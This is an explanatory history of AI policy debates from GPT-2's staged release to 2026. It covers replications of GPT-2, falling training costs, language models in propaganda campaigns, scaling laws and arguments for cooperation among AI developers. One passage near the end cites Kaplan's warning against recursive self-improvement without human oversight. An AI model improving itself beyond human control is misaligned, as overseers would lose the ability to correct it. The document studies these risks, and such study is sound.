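These results also bear on the argument for publishing large models. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. It concluded that researchers should release strong generators because these are the best defence. But OpenAI's best detector was a different kind of model, which cannot easily write text and has less than a quarter of the full GPT-2's parameters. If such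 a model works as well or better, defenders need plenty of samples of machine-written text more than they need the generator.

Zellers and colleagues also provided some experimental evidence for OpenAI's fears, which had lacked it. They had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda websites. Readers rated the rewritten articles more trustworthy than the originals, with an average of 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

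### The copies

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Leahy's attempt shows that copying GPT-2's design did not guarantee the same ability. According to his post *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he used a more powerful machine than OpenAI's and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money on top of the free computing Google provided. On 6 June Leahy announced that he planned to publish his model, and on 13 June he dropped the plan.

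That day, in *Addendum*, Leahy published test scores that OpenAI had helped him calculate. They measure perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A score of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely words. On one test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. He had not realised how weak his model was because he had mixed his training and test data and taken his sample texts from a half-trained version. People had argued for a week about whether he should publish the model, and he now thought it was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

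The two Brown University master's students succeeded two months later. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. The two students had no experience with language models and adapted Grover's published code. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the same as Howard's first estimate in February. Like Zellers and colleagues, they argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

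Salesforce's model CTRL could write an article to match an invented CNN web address with a date and a subject. *CTRL* (2019) explained that the company was releasing every version because science depends on openness and because voluntary moratoriums had a poor record with technologies that have many uses. The researchers had first asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release, and had held an exercise to imagine malicious uses. They also attached a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force. With these steps, Salesforce adopted much of the caution that OpenAI had called for.

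### Clark's verdict in 2024

In June 2024, Clark wrote in issue 375 of *Import AI* that every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list had since happened, mostly with much better systems released much later. He thought the effects had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues expected, and that the internet "still has integrity". They had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the internet with low-grade machine-written text, usually to make money and without malice.

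Clark thought he and his colleagues had misjudged who would misuse the technology. They had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few organisations had OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use. Clark was slightly unfair to his colleagues, because OpenAI's November 2019 report, which he co-wrote, had warned that a simple public tool for generating text would let unskilled people misuse the technology, though it could not say when such a tool would appear.

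He also accepted the criticism that OpenAI had not tested its fears. For example, it had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online but had run no experiment to support this. He contrasted this with the research on fake news articles, which had given the discussion some facts. That research appeared after OpenAI had decided to withhold the model.

Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to copy it, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He gave Grover, CTRL and the Brown copy as examples. The evidence is strongest for the Brown group, whose post begins by explaining that OpenAI had not released its largest model. Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover, thanked OpenAI in a footnote for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation, which suggests that the publicity influenced them, but not that they were acting out of defiance. Salesforce's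 researchers gave more general reasons for CTRL. Even if Clark is right, the extra copies did not necessarily increase harm, because publishing the model in February would have made it available at once to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

The episode led Clark to prefer a few modest policy ideas that would be good in any future over ambitious ones designed for a particular danger. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, meaning that governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, restrict openly available models or pause AI development worldwide. He worried that people who expect AI to destroy humanity feel justified in proposing almost anything, and do not notice how much opposition they create. The only 2019 recommendation he still fully supported was that governments monitor AI.

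Clark wrote that strict regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, but he was not sure anyone had worked out how much freedom or opportunity it would take away. He worked for a company that a licensing law would have covered, so his new caution about regulation also suited his employer. But he applied the same doubts to his own side, and asked whether people making confident claims about models like Anthropic's Claude 3 were repeating the mistakes of 2019.

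### The falling price of a copy

Clark's last argument was that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubled it to $100,000 to be conservative. He then estimated that training it in 2024 would cost $250, and doubled that to $500. The result is a 200-fold fall, but doubling both numbers leaves the ratio unchanged, so it doesn't make the estimate more conservative. Doubling only the 2024 cost would give a 100-fold fall.

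Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced the full GPT-2 for $672 in July 2024, a month after Clark's essay, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Willison quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he could train a slightly better model for about $73. The $20 that Willison mentioned in 2024 was the cost of training the smallest version, which OpenAI had never withheld. The table uses Karpathy's estimate of the original training cost.

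| Date | Cost of training a model like the full GPT-2 | Basis | Fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $43,000 | Price of renting the machines OpenAI used | – |
| June 2024 | $500 | Clark's doubled estimate | 86-fold |
| July 2024 | $672 | Karpathy's training run | 64-fold |
| January 2026 | $73 | Karpathy's later training run | 589-fold |

Clark was somewhat too optimistic about the price in 2024, but roughly right about the trend. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, or 98-fold over five years. At that rate, the cost would only have halved during the nine months of OpenAI's staged release. Falling prices mean that a model like GPT-2 can't be kept from people permanently, but they had little to do with the copies made in 2019, which appeared because the price was already low enough for Google to give students the computing for free.

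### Influence campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from the two years after Clark's essay confirms that propagandists use language models, but does not establish how much difference the models make. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined a campaign that had used AI to rewrite news articles as propaganda. The texts contained leaked prompts, or instructions to the model that should not have been published. The researchers concluded that the campaign had most likely used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which anyone can download.

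According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how readily 17 models can be drawn into Russian, Chinese and Iranian information operations, AI companies increasingly report that state-backed groups misuse their products. However, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) states that nobody had yet confirmed a state running a significant operation with models hosted on a company's servers. Both can be true if the operations that companies caught were small. Companies can watch for misuse on their own servers, but not in models people have downloaded. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in 2019, when it could read public forums but not private ones.

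Clark's view that the harm has been modest is harder to check. *InfoOps Bench* cites experiments in which AI-written text changed people's attitudes, but people in an experiment agree to read the text, while a real campaign has to compete for attention online. None of the three studies measures fraud or spam, which OpenAI also feared. Clark offered no measurements, so his judgement that the internet had survived does not meet the standard of evidence he set for OpenAI's warnings.

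### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

The evidence was much stronger than in 2019, when OpenAI had not tested its fears and it was hard to say what level of writing ability would be dangerous. Hacking is easier to test, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

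Epoch AI's second finding matters for Glasswing because organisations have to find flaws before they can fix them. Still, they had a specific task for the extra time. Brundage and colleagues' 2018 comparison with computer security therefore suited a hacking model far better than it had suited GPT-2.

Anthropic also had an intermediate option that OpenAI lacked in 2019, when releasing GPT-2 meant letting people download it and keep it permanently. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. It kept the model on its own servers and added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

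## What did they say about scaling, and why did it raise the stakes?

OpenAI made GPT-2 by enlarging an earlier model more than tenfold, and in 2019 its staff worried less about GPT-2 than about even larger models. Between 2018 and 2020, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues published evidence that AI systems would keep improving as developers trained them with more compute. If they were right, powerful AI would depend more on money and chips than on new ideas, and could arrive sooner than most researchers expected. They said little in public about what this meant for safety.

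### A 300,000-fold increase

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez (who later joined Anthropic but was not a founder) estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, the rule that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

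The two figures agree. Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take 61 months, or just over five years. That is roughly the time between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from late 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), the post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which barely changes the total.

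In an appendix to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Amodei and Hernandez explained how they estimated the computation used in training. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second. AlexNet's makers had trained it for five or six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops. If the processors ran at a third of full speed, the total was 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or just under 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the program's calculations directly gave 0.0054. They aimed to be right only to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to establish a 300,000-fold rise.

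They had selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the most ambitious experiments rather than AI research in general. They also listed important work that had used very little compute, such as the transformer, the network design that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had taken only 0.089 petaflop/s-days.

Amodei and Hernandez connected this growth to risk more directly than the founders' later papers on scaling did. As long as the trend continued, they wrote, "it's worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities". They added that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". They did not name the capabilities they expected or describe a catastrophe. As with the fire alarm in Amodei's 2017 interview, they urged preparation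 without making a confident forecast.

### Could spending keep up?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth in compute "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if it continued. Amodei and Hernandez accepted that cost would eventually stop it. But they thought the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away".

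But at the rate they had measured, those limits were not far away. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes between 17 and 18 doublings, or five years at 3.4 months each. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take about six.

The trend slowed well before that. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, going by the 300,000-fold figure. Over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, the trend implied another 500-fold increase. GPT-3 was arguably the largest training run up to that time, but it used only "several thousand petaflop/s-days", according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced it. Amodei and Hernandez had written that it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop in the short term, but they had not predicted that it would continue. Still, anyone who had prepared for 2020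 by extending their line would have expected a far larger model than GPT-3.

### A formula for error

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably, but they did not measure by how much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured the improvement for language models. All ten authors worked at OpenAI, though Kaplan was also at Johns Hopkins. Four of them later co-founded Anthropic: Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research; Brown, who helped develop the software; and Dario Amodei, who gave guidance. Clark and Olah are also thanked in the acknowledgements.

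The researchers measured each model's error, or loss, on text it had not seen. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

They found that loss follows a power law. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, the loss is

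L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. If N grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, so it falls by 16%. The table applies the formula to four sizes of model. The last column converts the loss into perplexity, the measure that showed how weak Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 17 |
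| 1 billion | 2.38 | 11 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 5.3 |

The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the last two rows were forecasts in January 2020. The returns diminish, and by this formula a developer needs a model about 9,000 times larger to halve the loss. But the improvement is regular, so a company can train small models cheaply, fit the curve and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. This made it less risky to spend a great deal on one model.

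Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold altered the loss by only a few per cent. To make the best use of ten times as much compute, they recommended making the model about five times larger and training it on only about twice as much data.

They knew the laws had to fail somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, and they expected the laws to break down by that point, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. But GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days by their method of counting, more than a third of the 10,000.

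"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" has no section on risk. The passage most relevant to safety is in the discussion, where Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, which can look smooth without showing which inventions are behind it. A developer might therefore know in advance how well a model will predict text but not what it will be able to do. This is an important problem for anyone preparing for a dangerous capability, but they discussed it only as a question about performance.

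### GPT-3 puts the formula to the test

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, counting Mann, later co-founded Anthropic. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains", and Dario Amodei designed and led the research. Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts, while Askell and Girish Sastry ran the tests with human readers.

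The prediction held when Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. GPT-3 could also do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Tested this way on addition, it got every two-digit sum right and 80% of three-digit sums. A model with 13 billion parameters got about half of the two-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones.

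Under the 2020 formula, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 18%, so the arithmetic scores are a good example of how a smooth improvement in loss can hide a large change in ability. The researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems when they searched the training data, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers.

The test most relevant to misuse involved news articles. The researchers had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words to go with 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

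| Source of the generated articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers did no better with articles of about 500 words. Only 12% of those who gave an opinion recognized the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. A program selected and formatted the articles, so nobody could pick the best ones by hand. The test was stricter than the early GPT-2 surveys, which measured whether readers found a story credible, but it also didn't measure whether an article changed anyone's mind. GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines and invented them, so a reader who checked the details could have done much better.

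### Misuse, bias and energy

Brown and colleagues listed possible harms in a section called "Broader Impacts": misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and the abuse of legal and governmental processes. They called GPT-3's ability to write several convincing paragraphs "a concerning milestone". They did not expect an immediate wave of misuse, because OpenAI, which was still watching forums where people discussed fraud and disinformation, had found few experiments with language models and no successful use since the spring of 2019. Professional threat analysts had also seen no change in the operations of state-backed groups.

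They thought the models' unreliability was holding propagandists back. Even if an automated account's posts are incoherent only 1% of the time, a person still has to read all of them before they go out. They expected researchers to eventually build models reliable and steerable enough to interest propagandists, but didn't say when.

The section also covers bias and energy. When the researchers gave GPT-3 phrases such as "The detective was a", it was more likely to continue with a male word for 83% of the 388 occupations they tried. It also associated terrorism with Islam more than with other religions. Training took a great deal of energy, but they estimated that writing 100 pages with the finished model used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

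These harms do not include AGI or accidents of the kind Amodei had described in 2016. But Brown and colleagues expected language models to move in that direction. In their list of limitations, they wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be "better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They suggested that one way past the limits of pure prediction was to learn the objective from people, the method that Christiano, Amodei and Brown had developed as safety research.

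In public, the founders tied scaling to danger only loosely. Amodei and Hernandez called for preparation in general terms. Clark told Congress in 2019 that technical weaknesses would "scale up" with computing power. None of them argued in these texts that scaling would soon produce AGI and that AGI might be catastrophic. Readers could reach that conclusion themselves by combining the scaling papers with Amodei's 2017 interview.

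### What Amodei recalled later

Amodei has since described a much stronger belief. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in about 2017 he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as compute, the quantity and quality of data, and an objective that keeps working at large scale. In 2023 he told Fortune that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving almost without end as developers added compute. He said the group also believed that scale would not be enough without work on alignment, which means giving AI systems the right goals and values. In 2025 he again described 2019 and 2020 as the years when the group saw what scaling could do.

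He gave these accounts after Anthropic's founding, when he knew that scaling had worked and ran a company built on it. The GPT-3 paper supports the first belief, since it credits two of the future founders with predicting the gains, and OpenAI would probably not have paid for the model if nobody had expected it to work. The public papers offer less support for the second, since they mention learning from human feedback mainly as a way to make language models more useful. The group may well have discussed the danger more frankly in private, as OpenAI's staff did before they announced GPT-2. It also concluded that it needed to work on the largest models, as it explained elsewhere.

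### Does lower error mean understanding?

Some researchers doubted that better prediction would lead to general ability. Brown and colleagues quoted critics who had written earlier in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". The critics had cited a test of guessing a passage's last word, on which GPT-2 had scored 63%. Doubling the size of the best model had recently raised its score by only 1.5 percentage points, to a record 68%. GPT-3 scored 76%, or 86% when it was given a few examples first.

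This answered the claim that progress on the test had stalled, but not the critics' deeper objection that a system needs experience of the world, not just text, to understand language. Clark had given a similar reason in 2016 for doubting that machines would soon write well. Brown and colleagues partly agreed, writing that GPT-3 lacked "a large amount of context about the world" and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. The model did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another. They concluded that scaling pure prediction would probably reach a limit.

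Whether a model understands what it writes matters less for safety than it seems, because a model without understanding can still produce propaganda or, if it can write working code, break into a computer. Although the objection that GPT-3 lacked understanding was a good reason to doubt that it was close to AGI, it didn't justify ignoring the growth in what such models could do.

### The 2022 correction

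In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the 2020 advice on model size and data was wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the 2020 rule as increasing model size in proportion to compute to the power of 0.73, and data in proportion to compute to the power of 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following that rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow about equally, so with the same tenfold increase in compute, each would grow about 3.2-fold.

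OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter, whereas the later work recommended about 20. OpenAI could have had a better model for the same compute by training a smaller one on more text.

The correction changed the training recipe but not the main claim, that loss falls predictably with compute. If anything, it strengthened the case for taking scaling seriously, because developers had been getting less from their compute than they could. A more basic weakness is that researchers still do not know why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they had no theory to derive it from. Without one, anyone who extends the curve is relying on the fact that it has held so far.

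### Scaling in 2026

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their loss, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wanted developers to use them to set shared safety standards, although releasing them showed competitors where OpenAI stood. The figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures cannot be compared with those from 2020 because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code.

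In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This is surprising under a power law, because each further fall in loss of the same size should take more compute than the last. The 2020 exponent for compute, 0.050, was measured on web text and may not apply to code, but it gives a rough estimate of the compute needed. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 would take about 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 about 45 times as much. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its compute 45-fold in a year, so better methods probably account for much of the change.

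gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The steep line may therefore show a company catching up, in which case it will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had tested the models on a small amount of text. A few more models should settle which explanation is right.

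On any of these readings, pretraining has not reached the limit that critics expected. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thought the data confirmed what he had argued the year before. But loss misses much of the improvement in models. Mowshowitz pointed out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. He attributed nearly all of that progress to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss that scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

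The GPT-3 paper was right that prediction alone would need help from other methods. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much these methods add by comparing reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did among the best models of this kind. If the same is true at the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

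Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed whether companies should use loss to decide when to slow down. In 2020 he had treated loss as a measure of performance. Now he wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control, and considered how loss could help. He called it an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic said companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, and would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards.

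## Why did they argue that rival AI developers should cooperate?

Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI staff including Amodei, Clark and Askell argued that rival AI developers should cooperate on safety. Without cooperation, they argued, each would feel pressure to cut corners, because a developer that delays a powerful system to make it safer may lose to a competitor that doesn't. They did not want companies to stop competing in general, although OpenAI promised to stop in one situation.

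### Friends at DeepMind

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI did research with DeepMind partly because he wanted the two organisations to work together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and they also thought about AGI and took safety seriously. He said conflict was less likely if people at the leading laboratories were friends, because they would have less to fear from each other and could settle their disagreements. He also encouraged listeners to apply to DeepMind's safety team.

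Wiblin had asked how to prevent an arms race, and Amodei doubted that friendship would be enough. He did not know whether it would work with many organisations, or with newcomers who joined after seeing how powerful AI was. He hoped they would cooperate too, but said it was "not an easy thing". His doubt was reasonable, because developers cannot rely on friendship with a company whose leaders they don't know, and even friends may still want to win the race.

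### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

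The promise could give the leading project more time for safety work. For example, a laboratory six months ahead of OpenAI and two years ahead of everyone else could spend up to six months on extra safety work before OpenAI caught up. If OpenAI joined it, the laboratory could spend up to two years.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and people who think their own laboratory is the most careful may never decide that a rival qualifies. The Charter also gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

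In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the Charter's promise as part of its effort to give itself the right incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, does not include the promise, but the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. In *Our principles*, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply even when OpenAI is ahead, but it does not commit OpenAI to give up competing.

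### How competition could weaken safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the most detailed case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All three worked at OpenAI, but only Askell later joined Anthropic. Clark commented on a draft and, with Askell and Brundage, signed OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), so at least one of Anthropic's founders publicly supported the argument.

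Askell had presented it at Harvard that April. According to the announcement of her talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), she started from a question: if competition makes companies neglect safety, why doesn't this happen more often in other industries?

Askell and her colleagues argued that customers, courts and regulators usually make unsafe products unprofitable, but that all three might be too weak to do so for AI.

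Customers avoid dangerous products if they can recognise them. But people who buy an AI system can't inspect a neural network for faults, and its developers may not understand it much better. The harm may also fall on someone other than the buyer. When a court buys software to predict which defendants are dangerous, the defendants suffer from its mistakes.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, but some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have no single culprit. A company also can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, its owners lose at most a hundredth of that, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

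Regulators need to understand a technology that changes faster than they can write rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Askell and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could even increase the danger.

They then argued that a careful company has to pay for testing and better data, and may have to abandon a profitable product. The first company to release a new kind of system, on the other hand, can win customers who find it hard to switch later, and can hire scarce researchers before its rivals do. If one company saves time by doing less safety work, the others fall behind and have a reason to do less too. The companies may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

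Drug companies also want to be first. Askell and colleagues thought these companies avoid such a race mainly because lawsuits and regulators make unsafe drugs so expensive for them.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that companies benefit from being first. A later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists have found that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this and described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, though they did not believe this, and warned that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

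### A game for two companies

Askell and colleagues used "cooperate" to mean that a company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, though it can still compete in everything else. They described the choice as a game between two companies. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, with the first company's result listed first.

| | Second company is careful | Second company rushes |
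|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| First company rushes | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second company is careful, the first gets 8 points by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the second company rushes, the first gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing earns 2 more points in both cases, so both companies rush and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had been careful.

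Let p be the probability that the other company is careful. Being careful is the better choice when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

In this formula, a is a company's result if both companies are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it rushes, and d if both rush. Askell and colleagues used the formula to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. The examples are from OpenAI's summary.

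- High trust (a higher p): companies can show each other what they spend on safety.
- Shared upside (a higher a): people who fight fraud at different companies meet to exchange methods, because all of them benefit.
- Low exposure (a higher b): electronics makers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so those that complied had little to fear from one that didn't.
- Low advantage (a lower c): a company that ignores the standard for USB connectors makes a product that fits hardly anything.
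- Shared downside (a lower d): after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up its own safety inspectorate, because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry.

Trust alone does not help in the invented game, because even a company that is certain its rival will be careful gets more by rushing. Suppose that customers learn to tell careful work from rushed work and desert a company that rushes while its rival is careful, so that c falls from 8 to 5. Being careful is then worth 6p and rushing is worth 3p + 2, so being careful is better if p is above two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be careful should be careful too, but at 50% it should still rush.

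A law can do more. If a regulator takes 3 points from every company that rushes, c falls to 5 and d to −1. Being careful is then better whatever the rival does, and the companies don't need to trust each other. But if the regulator catches only half of the companies that rush, the average penalty is 1.5 points, and rushing is again the better choice.

Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies interact repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate. This makes cooperation easier than it would be if they interacted only once. They conceded in a footnote that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single interaction. The threat of retaliation would therefore help least if AI suddenly became much more powerful, when mistakes might do the most damage.

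### What could companies do?

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies. Developers should correct false beliefs, such as that they can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. They should research shared problems together, for example by building datasets for safety research or defences against faked media. They should let outsiders see more of their work, perhaps by explaining how they decide what to publish or by paying people to find faults. And they should reward high standards with praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware, and support penalties for low standards.

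They described the staged release of GPT-2, then under way, and the University of Washington's handling of Grover as experiments in responsible publication. Several other developers followed OpenAI's example that year, but none gave up much by waiting a few months to publish a free research model. The strategies would face a harder test once companies had products to sell.

### Private regulators and public claims

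Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, wanted to make safety compulsory without relying on governments to write detailed rules. A government would set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show they achieved it. Every developer would have to hire one but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government could take away the licence of any that missed the goal. Clark and Hadfield hoped this would attract money and engineers to regulation. They imagined that OpenAI's safety and policy team might become a private regulator of this kind.

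A regulator may go easy on the companies that pay it. Clark and Hadfield examined two similar cases. Bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies to assess their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many of the securities that collapsed in 2008. The American aviation authority let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety certification for the company's aircraft, and two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work but had reviewed only nine of them in a year.

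Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators need strong public supervision. Governments would still need experts they lack, which was part of the problem Clark and Hadfield had set out to solve, but supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising a thousand companies. They found a more hopeful example in medical devices. Five countries accept safety audits from the same approved private firms, and the number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth shows that the scheme is popular with manufacturers, but not that it makes devices safer, and Clark and Hadfield said it was too early to judge.

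They also admitted that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a given type of AI. This is a serious limitation, because few companies build the most capable systems. The proposal is better suited to their main example, commercial drones, where regulators would test whether attackers could fool the image-recognition software. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, puts more weight on another benefit, that people inside an industry can alert regulators to dangers that politicians overlook.

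Any penalty depends on finding out who is cutting corners. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to find out. Only Clark among them later co-founded Anthropic, and Askell joined it. Most of the 59 authors had contributed ideas or work but did not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

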